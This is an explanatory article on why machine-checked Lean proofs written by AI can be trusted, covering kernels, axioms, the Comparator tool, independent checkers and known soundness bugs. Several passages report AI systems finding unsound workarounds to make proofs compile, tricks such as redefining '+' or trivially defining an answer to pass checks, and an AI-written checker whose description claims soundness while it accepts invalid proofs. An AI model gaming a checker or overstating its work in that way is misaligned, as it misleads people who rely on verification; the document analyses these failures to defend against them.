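# Trusting machine-checked proofs written by AI, and what verified code does and does not guarantee

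## What a machine-checked proof is and what its acceptance shows

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument that spells out every step in a formal language and that a computer program has checked and accepted. The program is part of a proof assistant, which is software for writing and mechanically checking definitions, statements and proofs in such a language. Mathematicians use proof assistants to check long arguments for gaps, and engineers use them to prove that a program does what it should. Lean is the most widely used, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. Others include Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Mizar.

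Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, where the purpose of such tools was to show that software had no bugs. In *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, an October 2026 interview in Superinteressante, he recalls that proving a program correct cost about ten times as much as building it, so only critical code such as cryptography was worth the expense. AI systems have since lowered that cost. De Moura gives the example of Kevin Buzzard's five-year project to put Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and says AI did the work in 11 days.

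Machine-checked proofs have also grown longer. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. The solution is backed by hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean. In November Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the best-known open conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, far more than anyone can read. A day later the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, said it had run the code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

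Whether such confidence is justified depends on several things that are easy to confuse. The first is what the checker receives and what it does with that input.

### From source text to proof term

Andrej Bauer's *What is a formal proof?* (Mathematics and Computation, 2016) describes a formal proof as a complete derivation tree, with the conclusion at the root and every inference that leads to it above. Bauer writes that its purpose is to convince machines and, indirectly, people. Nobody wants to write such a tree by hand, so a proof assistant lets users write something shorter and builds the tree from that.

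A very small theorem is enough to show the process: from "p and q", infer "q and p". Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, use it as an example. Slightly adapted, it reads:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement, which is the theorem written in the formal language. For a less trivial theorem, the formal statement also includes every definition it uses. Here `p` and `q` are any two propositions, `h` names an assumed proof of "p and q", and `q ∧ p` is the goal. The lines after `by` are tactics, which are commands for building a proof. `constructor` splits the goal into its two halves, and each `exact` supplies the proof of one half.

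Lean turns this text into a derivation in stages, which Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* sets out. A parser converts the characters into a syntax tree. Macro expansion replaces shorthand with more basic syntax. Then comes elaboration, the translation from the convenient language that people write into a much simpler core language, with everything explicit that the author left implicit. The tactics run during elaboration, and what they leave behind is a proof term, an expression in the core language that is itself the proof:

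```
fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) => And.intro h.right h.left
```

Lean rests on the idea that a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a value of that type, just as 7 is a value of the type "natural number". A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The term above is such a function. It takes the two halves of `h` and puts them together in the opposite order.

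The kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that alone decides whether to accept a proof, then checks this term. `h` has the type `p ∧ q`, so `h.right` has the type `q` and `h.left` has the type `p`. The rule `And.intro` takes proofs of two propositions and gives a proof of their conjunction, in the same order, so the whole expression has the type `q ∧ p`. The kernel compares this type with the one in the theorem's statement and accepts the term because they match. If the author had written `And.intro h.left h.right`, the kernel would have computed the type `p ∧ q` and rejected the term. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, treats a proof's correctness as entirely a matter of this comparison. The two types can be written differently, as long as they become the same once the kernel has unfolded definitions and carried out computations.

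The kernel checks a proof of 17 million lines by repeating the same steps many more times. The kernel stays the same size, about 8,000 lines of C++ by Freer and Subramanian's count. The tactics, the automation and any AI system that writes the proof are outside the kernel. They can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, because if an error in them produces an invalid term, the kernel rejects it. Adam Chlipala, quoted in *Type Checking in Lean 4*, calls this property the de Bruijn criterion, meaning that one can believe a proof by relying on the small program that checks it, regardless of how the proof was found.

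Whether the kernel accepts a proof also does not depend on who wrote it. Freer and Subramanian write the little theorem in three styles and get the same proof term each time. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) settled 22,028,942 questions of the form "does this algebraic law imply that one?" with a mixture of human-written and automatically generated proofs. Lean validated them all, so the project did not need moderators to read every contribution, which would have been impossible with so many.

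Not every proof assistant keeps a proof term. In the other common design, which Isabelle follows, a theorem is a protected value that a program can obtain only by calling one of a few trusted inference functions. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course text from Peano Lab, compares the two designs and points out that neither is automatically sound, since a mistake in a trusted function is as damaging as one in a kernel. The advantage of a proof term is that one can store it, send it to someone else and check it again with a different program.

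Most theorems also draw on earlier ones. In Lean these usually come from Mathlib, the community's mathematical library, which held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors in March 2026. The kernel has checked the theorems, but a definition has no proof to check, so someone who uses Mathlib's real numbers or derivatives relies on other people to have defined them sensibly.

### Axioms, and the word "sorry"

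An axiom is a statement that a formal system accepts without proof. Anyone can declare one in Lean, and Lean cannot check that it is consistent with the other axioms. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual gives an example in which one line declares the proposition `False` as an axiom and a second line derives 2 = 5 from it. The kernel correctly accepts both, since anything follows from a falsehood.

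Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` concerns the construction of new objects by treating related old ones as the same. One can build the integers, for example, from pairs of natural numbers, where (a, b) stands for a − b, so that (5, 3) and (4, 2) both give 2. The axiom makes such related pairs equal in the new type.
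- `Classical.choice` produces an element of any type that has at least one, without specifying which.

A fourth axiom, `sorryAx`, should not appear in finished work. People write long proofs in pieces, and an author who wants to postpone a step writes `sorry` in its place. Lean then fills the hole with `sorryAx`, which proves anything at all. The file still compiles, with a warning, but the editor shows the usual blue tick marks for a theorem that merely depends on the unfinished one. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems, so an unfinished step anywhere in the chain appears as `sorryAx`.

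The same list of axioms shows whether a proof depends on Lean's compiler, a much bigger program than the kernel. Some proofs contain computations too large for the kernel, and Lean can run them as compiled code instead, up to 10,000 times faster according to Freer and Subramanian. The result then enters the proof as an axiom, which appears in the list.

### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

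For everyday work, tick marks and a clean list of axioms are enough if the author is honest. But Lean's developers explicitly put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. An AI system doesn't need bad intentions to produce such a proof. Freer and Subramanian argue that a language model under pressure to produce code that compiles will find workarounds, whether or not they are sound.

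Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gave a two-line example of a misleading theorem that Lean accepts. The first line redefines the plus sign, within that file, as multiplication, and the second states and proves the theorem 1 + 0 = 0. The file compiles, the list of axioms shows nothing unexpected, and replaying the finished proof through the kernel produces no error. Lean also prints the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel worked correctly, since the proposition it checked was "one times zero equals zero", which is true. Rute proposed comparing each submission with a reference statement from someone else, using a tool that Lean's developers officially support.

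Lean's developers have since built such a tool, originally for competitions in which AI systems submit Lean proofs. Lean's *Comparator* works like this:

1. A person whom the reader trusts writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and has `sorry` where the proof should be. A settings file names the theorem and lists the permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones.
2. Comparator compiles the submission, or solution file, in a sandbox, an isolated environment with very limited rights to write to the disk. Isolation matters because compiling a Lean file runs whatever programs its author put into it, and these could tamper with the challenge file or with Lean itself.
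3. An exporter, also in the sandbox, writes the submission's definitions, theorems and proof terms to an export file. This file is inert: it holds data and no code to run. Lean's ordinary compiled files load straight into memory, which would give a clever attacker an opening, and Comparator avoids loading them.
4. Outside the sandbox, Comparator compares the theorem in the submission with the one in the challenge, along with every definition that the statement uses. Rute's trick fails at this step, because the two plus signs have different definitions.
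5. Comparator checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
6. Lean's kernel rechecks everything in the export. The user can add a second proof checker (the general name for any program that accepts or rejects finished formal proofs), called nanoda, which other people wrote independently in the language Rust.

The company Axiom Math offers Comparator as an online service, and its documentation includes the log of a successful run. The log contains an expected warning that the challenge uses `sorry` and ends with "Your solution is okay!"

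A successful Comparator check means that the submitted theorem has the same statement as the challenge, that it uses only the permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts its proof. This assumes that the sandbox holds, that Comparator works correctly, and that the checkers in use do not all share the same error. These assumptions are part of the trusted base, which is everything that a proof's guarantee depends on but the proof does not cover. The trusted base also includes the operating system and the hardware.

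Comparator assumes that the user has never compiled the submission before the check, since doing so could already have compromised the challenge file. This assumption is awkward in practice. In a discussion on the Lean users' forum (Alexeev and Rute, 2025), Boris Alexeev said he often works on a solution file for a long time and so has nearly always compiled it before, and Jason Rute thought several of Comparator's assumptions unrealistic. The risk is surely small for someone checking their own honest work, but using a clean machine seems worth the modest effort when checking a stranger's 17 million lines.

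Comparator also has a limit that no sandbox can remove. Some challenges leave a definition for the submitter to fill in. For example, a submitter might have to define "the answer" and prove that the Riemann Hypothesis holds if and only if the answer does. The challenger expects "true" or "false", but a submitter can define the answer as the Riemann Hypothesis itself. The proof is then trivial and passes every check. Comparator's documentation therefore requires an additional reviewer, possibly a human, for all such challenges.

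### Compiled, accepted, true, and true as intended

Reports that "Lean has verified" a theorem can mean any of four things, and each is a stronger claim than the one before.

The fact that a file compiles is the weakest evidence that its proofs are correct. A file full of `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, compiles, and so does a file that derives 2 = 5 from an invented axiom.

Acceptance should mean that the proof term has passed the kernel's check and uses only axioms the reader permits. This shows that the formal statement can be derived from those axioms. Rejection shows much less, since a true statement can come with a bad proof.

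A derivation shows that the formal statement is true only if the rules and axioms behind it are reliable enough, and how reliable they must be depends on the theorem. For a theorem of the form "every whole number passes this mechanical test", they only need to be consistent. If the theorem were false, some number would fail the test, a finite calculation would show the failure, and Lean could turn that calculation into a proof. Lean would then prove both the theorem and its negation, which cannot happen if its rules and axioms are consistent. For other theorems, the axioms must also be true. Lean's manual includes both requirements.

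People usually want to know whether the intended claim is true, but the kernel has no access to that claim. Rute's 1 + 0 = 0 has an accepted proof and a true formal statement, but the claim a reader takes from it is false. The Navier–Stokes announcement raised the same question in earnest. Lean accepted the proof, as did checkers that community members had built themselves. Mathematicians continued to dispute whether the theorem answers the prize problem, and running a checker again could not have helped them settle it.

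### The argument for trust, in five premises

The step from "the checker accepted it" to "it is so" therefore needs an argument, and the argument has five premises.

1. The checker accepts only what its rules allow.
2. The rules and axioms are consistent.
3. The checker examined the theorem and the proof that the author submitted, and the proof assumes nothing on the side.
4. The formal statement is faithful, which is to say that it expresses what its author or reader means by the informal claim.
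5. For a program, the formal model matches what runs.

Premises 1 and 3 together show that the formal statement can be derived from the permitted axioms. Adding premise 2 shows that the statement is true, though some theorems require a stronger assumption about the axioms. Premise 4 connects the formal statement to the claim that people care about, and premise 5 matters only when the theorem is about software. Extra support for one premise doesn't support the others. For example, agreement among ten independent checkers makes premise 1 very secure but provides no evidence for premise 4.

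Premise 3 is the one that computation comes closest to settling. A program is better than a person at listing axioms, comparing two formal statements symbol by symbol and replaying a proof on a clean machine. But people still have to decide which axioms to permit and make sure the machine is clean.

Premise 1 can be tested, but testing can't prove it. One can give a checker proofs known to be wrong, or run the same proof through several checkers and look for disagreement. Either test may expose a soundness bug, an error that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a user who runs several checkers has to trust only that they don't all share such a bug. Agreement among the checkers makes a shared bug less likely but doesn't rule it out.

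If someone derived `False` from the three standard axioms and a correct kernel accepted the derivation, that would refute premise 2 within seconds, but no number of failed attempts to derive `False` can establish it. The case for the premise has to come from mathematical argument about the rules, and from a judgement about whatever that argument assumes.

Premise 4 needs judgement throughout. Comparator can establish that a submission proves the same formal statement as the challenge file, but the person who wrote that file may have left out a condition or picked the wrong definition. Programs can help a reader inspect the statement, for instance by displaying it without its custom notation, but they can't check it against what the writer intended, because they can only compare one formal text with another. The same is true of a specification, the formal statement of what a program must do.

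Checking premise 5 takes both testing and judgement, and Lean's design shows why it is a separate premise. When someone defines a recursive function in Lean, the elaborator sends the compiler the definition with its recursion intact and sends the kernel a translation into more primitive operations. Any theorem about the function concerns the kernel's version, but the computer runs the compiler's version, which Lean translates into C and a C compiler translates into machine code. People can run a program and its model on the same inputs and compare the results, for as many inputs as time allows. They have to judge whether the model includes everything about the compiler, the operating system and the processor that could make a difference.

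## What checks the checker

Anyone who believes a theorem because a program accepted its proof needs some reason to believe the program. Hindustan Times compares the situation to one computer marking another's homework, which sounds circular. Spelled out, the worry becomes an argument that machine checking gives no reason to believe anything:

1. An unreliable author's proof gives no reason to believe its theorem until someone or something checks it.
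2. The proof is too long for people, so a program does the checking.
3. That program may be wrong, so it needs a check too.
4. Whatever checks the program may also be wrong, so it needs a check as well, and this never stops.
5. Therefore no check gives any reason to believe the theorem.

Unreliable authors need checking, and even good authors are unreliable when a proof is very long. Suppose an AI system has a 99.9999% chance of getting each line right, and errors in different lines are independent. The chance that 17 million lines contain no error is then about 4 in 100 million. Real errors are not independent and many are harmless, but a good record on short proofs is still weak evidence about a proof this long. People can't check it either. A person who read one line of the Riemann Hypothesis proof per second, understanding none of it, would need more than six months of reading day and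 night to finish.

Whether a checker needs its own check depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do, not merely on whether one is possible, since any program could contain an error. Every new proof needs its own check, but one thorough examination of a checker applies to every proof it processes, at least until someone changes the code.

A chain of checks can end when it reaches something short enough for a person to read and judge. In practice, each stage is shorter than the one before, which makes it easier to trust. The proof has 17 million lines, and Lean's kernel has about 8,000. *Lean4Lean* (Mario Carneiro, 2024) fits the core typing rules that a kernel has to follow into a single figure, except those for two extensions.

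If every check is fallible, no check gives certainty, but a fallible check can still give a very good reason to believe a proof is correct. Otherwise, a referee who read a ten-line proof would have no good reason to believe it, even after rereading it. Anyone who rejects all fallible checks therefore has to give up ordinary mathematics as well.

People can gain confidence in a proof checker by keeping it simple, reading its code, comparing it with other checkers, or proving it correct.

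### Keeping the checker simple

Robin Milner's first proof assistant, Stanford LCF (1972), stored every step of every proof and soon filled the computer's memory. In its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner and his colleagues discarded the proofs and kept only the theorems. To make this safe, they invented a programming language, ML, with a protected type for theorems, so that only a few trusted functions can produce one. One of these functions takes the theorem "if A then B" and the theorem A, and returns the theorem B. If the two versions of A differ, it reports an error. Isabelle and John Harrison's HOL Light, two later proof assistants, still follow this design.

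N. G. de Bruijn's Automath project, which began in Eindhoven in 1967, instead kept the proofs, in a language simple enough for other people to write their own checkers. The de Bruijn criterion, by which a small checker is enough to trust a proof from any source, is named after him.

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), Robert Pollack explains that a suspicious reader doesn't have to trust the author's proof assistant, because the reader can choose or write a different checker and run it on the author's proof. Pollack points out that a program can check whether something is a derivation in a given formal system, but can't determine what the derived statement means.

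A checker also follows rules that someone wrote down, unlike the AI systems that write proofs, whose output depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read as rules. The checker gives the same verdict every time on the same input. A confident explanation in a proof's comments might sway a human referee or an AI reviewer, but it has no effect on a kernel.

A simple kernel has fewer places for errors, but it can still contain one, and it is hard to keep simple. HOL Light's kernel has about 400 lines, a twentieth of the length of Lean's. Much of Lean's extra code is there for speed and convenience. Besides computing and comparing types, Lean's kernel handles inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their elements. *Type Checking in Lean 4* also describes optional shortcuts for arithmetic and text.

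Adding features to a kernel can introduce soundness bugs. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. For Lean 4, the developers added fast arithmetic on large numbers and more complicated inductive types, among other things, and introduced some soundness bugs in the process.

AI systems now write checkers too, which weakens the contrast between the checker and the author. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that runs Lean checkers on a shared set of tests, includes one written entirely by an AI agent using Claude Code. Its entry on the site, *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, describes the program as sound by construction on whatever it accepts, but the program accepts two of the 97 invalid proofs in the test suite. People can still read and test the checker like any other program, and in this case the tests were much better evidence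 than the description.

### Reading the kernel, and what a reader can't see

A specialist could read 8,000 lines of code carefully within weeks, but to find mistakes, they would need a separate account of the rules to compare the code with. Carneiro's 2019 thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, gave one for Lean 3, but Lean 4 added some features that change the theory enough that the thesis no longer applies directly.

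People who read a checker's code also tend to miss the bugs its developer missed. Carneiro observes that soundness bugs usually occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong, which is why testing rarely finds them. A reader who thinks about the code the same way may well miss them too. Most people who use Lean will never read the kernel, so they rely on the word of those who have.

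A more basic problem is that people read source code, while the computer runs machine code that a compiler has made from it. Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, explained the danger in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". Someone who controls a compiler can alter it to insert a hidden flaw whenever it compiles a particular program, and to insert the alteration itself whenever it compiles a new version of the compiler. They can then restore the compiler's original source code. The alteration then passes from each compiled version to the next, and reading the source won't reveal it because no source file contains it. An attacker could use this method to make a proof assistant's kernel accept one chosen false proof, even though the kernel's published source is correct.

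David A. Wheeler developed a reply that he calls diverse double-compiling, first in a 2005 paper and then in his 2009 dissertation. Take a compiler that people normally build with an earlier copy of itself, and suppose that someone distrusts the copy on their machine. In the simplest case, the test goes like this:

1. Compile the compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. The machine code that comes out will look different from the suspect copy, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should behave as the source code prescribes.
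2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source code again. Compilers that behave identically give identical output for identical input, so the result should match the suspect copy bit for bit.

If the suspect copy contains Thompson's alteration, the match fails unless the unrelated compiler contains a corresponding attack. The unrelated compiler can be slow and otherwise poor, as long as it translates this one piece of source code correctly. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that Wolfgang Goerigk had deliberately corrupted in earlier research. The test exposed the corruption. A match shows that the machine code corresponds to the source code, but people still have to read the source code to find out whether it is harmless, and they have to trust the machine that did the comparing.

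Proof checking already has some of this protection, because people have written Lean checkers in many languages. The Lean Kernel Arena has checkers in C++, Rust, Haskell, C#, COBOL and x86-64 assembly, which needs no compiler in the usual sense. An attacker would have to corrupt many different tools in a coordinated way to make all of the checkers accept the same false proof. Some of these tools share software, which weakens the protection somewhat. Rust's compiler and the C compiler that comes with Lean both use LLVM for the last stage of translation.

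### Comparing independent checkers

Carneiro lists three ways to prevent or correct mistakes in a proof assistant: test it, write it again independently, and verify it formally. Lean 3 had several independent checkers, but Lean 4 changed so much that they no longer worked. His Lean4Lean was the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. According to the Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), it has since accepted all 175,187 modules of the Riemann Hypothesis proof.

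A second checker adds less protection if it is likely to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each of two checkers has a 1-in-100 chance of accepting a certain false proof. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both accept it is 1 in 10,000. If they share a tenth of their errors, the chance is about 1 in 1,000, and adding more checkers that share those same errors hardly reduces it.

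Checkers share errors when one is a modified copy of another, or when their authors learned Lean's rules from the same code. Lean Kernel Arena's entry for the Rust checker kiota, *Checker "kiota"*, therefore emphasizes that its author wrote it from scratch instead of adapting nanoda, the independent checker that Comparator can run alongside Lean's own kernel. Kiota also recalculates some properties of inductive types instead of reading them from the export file.

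Comparing checkers can't expose a mistake in the rules themselves. If Lean's rules allowed a proof of `False`, every checker that implemented them correctly would accept it.

### What a proof about a checker can establish

A verified checker is a proof checker with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness. That proof may establish either or both of two theorems. The first is that every statement the program accepts can be derived by the rules of its logic. The second is that every statement derivable by those rules is true, which means the rules are consistent. Both are needed to show that the checker never accepts a false statement.

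Proving the theorem about the program is ordinary software verification, though it can be very hard. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 limits how the theorem about the rules can be proved. A consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can check its proofs.

Gödel found a way to express a system's consistency within the system itself. He assigned a number to every formula and every proof, so that "there is no proof of `False`" becomes a statement about whole numbers. He then constructed a sentence, G, that is equivalent within the system to "G has no proof in this system".

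Suppose the system is consistent but proves G. That proof is a finite object, so the system can confirm by calculation that it exists. The system therefore proves that G has a proof, which contradicts G. So a consistent system does not prove G. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside the system, so the system proves "if the system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent system can't do.

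Any proof that Lean's rules are consistent must therefore use an assumption that Lean can't prove, and someone who doubts Lean may doubt that assumption too. Moving to a stronger system only raises the same question about that system. The regress argument is right about this, because there is no final system that proves itself and all the others consistent. A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, since an inconsistent system can prove any statement, including that one.

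In *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison described HOL Light's kernel in HOL Light's own language and proved two results about it. First, HOL Light can prove the consistency of a weaker version of itself that lacks the axiom that an infinite set exists. Second, HOL Light can prove the consistency of its full logic if one adds an axiom that provides a larger universe of sets. In both cases the system doing the proving is stronger than the one it proves consistent, so neither result conflicts with Gödel's theorem.

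Using HOL Light to check HOL Light can be useful, even though a bug in the kernel could have let a false correctness proof through. Most bugs affect only unusual inputs, and the proof would have to trigger the bug in just the right way. Writing the proof also means accounting for every line of the kernel's logic, which is an effective way to find mistakes. Harrison's work did leave a gap, because he verified a detailed model of the kernel rather than the actual OCaml code, and the model left out the mechanism for making definitions.

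Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and their colleagues closed much of this gap with Candle (2022), a verified clone of HOL Light. They proved that every theorem Candle's machine code outputs is valid in higher-order logic, the logic that HOL Light uses. They built Candle on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and did all the proofs in a separate proof assistant, HOL4. CakeML's developers had already run the compiler on its own source code inside HOL4's logic, with a proof for each step down to machine code. Thompson's hidden alteration could enter this process only by affecting HOL4 itself.

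Someone who relies on Candle has to trust HOL4 and an assumption about sets that is strong enough to give higher-order logic a model. They also have to trust that the real processor matches its mathematical description.

For Rocq, the MetaRocq project (formerly MetaCoq) has verified a type checker in Rocq itself, along with the step that strips types and proofs from a program before it runs. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* shows that the checker is sound and also that it accepts every correct term. The second requirement led the project to a fault that made the official checker reject correct terms, and Coq 8.14 includes the fix.

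MetaRocq's proof takes as an axiom that every calculation in Rocq's core language eventually finishes, a property called normalization. The checker compares types by calculating with them, so without normalization nobody could show that it always reaches an answer. Rocq can't prove its own normalization, again because of Gödel's theorem. If every calculation finishes, one can fully simplify any proof of `False`. A fully simplified proof has to begin with one of the basic ways to build a proof of `False`, and there are none. Normalization therefore implies that Rocq is consistent. If Rocq is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove normalization either.

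### The set theory behind Lean

Carneiro's thesis showed that Lean is consistent if a certain set theory is. That theory is ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory) plus, for every whole number n, the axiom that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals.

Lean needs inaccessible cardinals because of how it organises types. A type of all types would lead to a paradox, so Lean arranges types in levels. The natural numbers and the real numbers belong to `Type 0`, `Type 0` itself belongs to `Type 1`, and so on. To interpret Lean in set theory, one turns each type into a set and each level into a set so large that no construction within the level can lead outside it. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size that works for this, because one can't reach it from smaller sets by taking all the subsets of a set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. Any single proof uses finitely many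 levels and so needs only finitely many inaccessible cardinals, but no fixed finite number is enough for all proofs.

The levels also let Lean do something similar to what Harrison did. For any fixed number of levels, Lean can in principle prove that the version of itself with only that many is consistent, by using higher levels to build a model of it. But it can't prove the single statement that all these versions are consistent.

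ZFC can't prove that inaccessible cardinals exist, but set theorists have studied them since the 1930s without finding a contradiction. Some algebraic geometers routinely assume a stronger principle for convenience. This record doesn't prove that inaccessible cardinals are consistent with ZFC, but a contradiction would be a major event in mathematics and would affect much more than Lean.

The Riemann Hypothesis needs only part of this assumption. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved it equivalent to an inequality about whole numbers. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n and let H be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis holds exactly when

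σ(n) ≤ H + e^H · ln H

for every n ≥ 1. The hypothesis is therefore equivalent to a claim that every whole number passes a mechanical test, and for such claims it is enough that Lean's rules and axioms are consistent. Inaccessible cardinals don't actually have to exist.

A person wrote the consistency proof, and such proofs can contain mistakes, which is why people want them checked by machine. While formalizing the theory of Lean, Carneiro found an error in his own thesis, in the proof of unique typing. This is the claim that if an expression has two types, Lean's rules make those types equal. His proof divided typing into numbered stages. Substituting an expression from stage j into one from stage i was supposed to give a result no later than the larger of i and j, but the result may not appear until stage i + j. Carneiro still expects unique typing to be true, but he now calls it a conjecture.

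The error doesn't affect the consistency proof, since the thesis also described a way to construct the model without unique typing. But it does affect the attempt to verify Lean4Lean, because proving that the checker follows the rules requires some form of unique typing. Carneiro has since proved parts of the checker correct, and the work has uncovered a soundness bug. In January 2026, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, the summary of a talk at the programming-languages conference POPL, still described the theory of Lean as not completely understood and its soundness proof as not yet formalized. Lean4Lean nevertheless does well in practice. In the tests reported in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, it accepts none of the invalid proofs and wrongly rejects seven valid ones, which is inconvenient but doesn't threaten soundness.

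### con-leche and its relatives

A newer checker, con-leche, may have a more complete proof. It is written in Lean and was one of the programs that accepted the exported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, according to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, published the same week, reports that both con-leche and nanoda have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

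That description is doubtful for nanoda, because a version then a week old accepted a supposed result about the Collatz conjecture that exploited a kernel bug. It also needs caution for con-leche, because Gödel's theorem limits what its proof can establish. If Lean could prove, without further assumptions, that con-leche never accepts a proof of `False` under the full rules of Lean, it would come very close to proving its own consistency. A theorem about con-leche must therefore be more modest. It might establish only that whatever the checker accepts has a derivation by Lean's rules, or it might cover a limited number of levels, or assume something like the inaccessible cardinals. Because these guarantees are very different, anyone who wants to rely on con-leche should read the theorem's formal statement and list of axioms, as with any other theorem in Lean.

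On the Lean Kernel Arena, con-leche gives no wrong answers but declines nine tests, three of them invalid proofs and six valid. A checker that declines what it can't handle is easier to verify, since the proof has to cover only the cases it accepts. Two other checkers, con-ron in Rust and con-agua in assembly, decline the same nine tests, which together with the names suggests a common design. A proof about con-leche, the Lean version, would not automatically cover the other two. Someone would also have to prove that they behave the same way, or verify each separately.

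The Arena also has a valid test named "con-leche", a 669-megabyte export file. The results page does not describe its contents, but the name suggests that it contains con-leche's own code and correctness proof. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accept it, including Lean's official kernel, lean4lean, nanoda and con-leche itself. Seven run out of time or decline the test, and the two that reject it also wrongly reject many other valid proofs.

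If the file does contain the correctness proof, con-leche's own acceptance of it adds little evidence, since a broken checker that accepted everything would accept it too. Acceptance by the other checkers is stronger evidence, because con-leche's theorem could then lack a real derivation only if all of them had errors that this particular proof happened to trigger. Con-leche would then provide a further reason to believe the proofs that both it and the official kernel accept. Although the checkers support each other, their agreement is still evidence, because each could have disagreed with the others.

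### Where the chain ends

Pollack thought that people can't believe a theorem without some understanding of their own, and he wanted to make that understanding possible even for proofs that nobody can read. A person who understands a short list of rules can write a program that applies them. The Lean Kernel Arena makes this easier than it used to be, with 141 small tutorial tests for people developing a new checker. The tests introduce the features of Lean's type system one at a time, starting with basic definitions. Someone who works through them will know from experience what it means for a checker to accept a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, though they won't understand the proof itself any better.

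Pollack also pointed out that believing a result from a computer, unlike believing one in ordinary mathematics, requires believing that a physical machine worked as intended. This is a belief about the physical world, so no checker, however much improved, can prove it. A faulty memory chip could in principle turn a rejection into an acceptance. One can run the checker again on different hardware, since a random fault is very unlikely to occur twice in the same place. This provides the same sort of evidence we have for trusting any scientific instrument.

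## How proof checkers have failed, and what a second checker adds

Proof checkers have accepted false statements more than once. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a July 2026 post on the blog Machine Logic, Isabelle's creator Lawrence Paulson points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and that another bad one could turn up any day. Such bugs used to do little harm because most of them need an input so strange that nobody writes it by accident, and the few people who went looking for them usually reported what they found. This is less reassuring now that AI systems write proofs nobody reads and have become good at finding bugs.

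### Searching for proofs of False

One way to test a checker is to try to make it accept a proof of `False` that uses no unusual axioms. Anyone who succeeds can then make the checker accept any statement. A success also refutes premise 1 (the checker accepts only what its rules allow) or premise 2 (the rules and axioms are consistent). If some step in the proof breaks a rule, the checker is at fault. Otherwise, the rules and axioms are inconsistent.

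In March 2026 Tristan Stérin had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 search for such proofs in Rocq and in three Lean checkers. It found seven for Rocq, two for nanoda, one for lean4lean and none for Lean's official kernel. Stérin cautioned that he had better tips from experts about where to look in Rocq, so the results don't establish that Lean is safer. They do suggest that an independent checker can easily be less reliable than the official one, though it can still be useful if its mistakes differ from the official checker's.

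Claude's failure to find faults in Lean's official kernel in March also turned out to be weak evidence that the kernel had none. Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for eight faults that could make Lean accept a false statement. People found at least five of them with the help of AI. Unless the developers introduced all eight after Claude's search, Claude missed at least one.

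### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved or disproved it in nearly a century.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, one of the creators of the verified checker Candle, published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and Chris Bailey's independent checker, nanoda, accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported it to Lean's developers as issue #14576. Leonardo de Moura later wrote a postmortem, which skybrian excerpted at length on the discussion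 site Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Gopinathan's reduction showed that the proof had nothing to do with Collatz. Nobody could turn a genuine disproof of the conjecture into a proof of `False` unless Lean's rules were inconsistent. A proof that depends on a soundness bug doesn't establish its conclusion, because the same trick also proves the opposite statement and 2 = 5.

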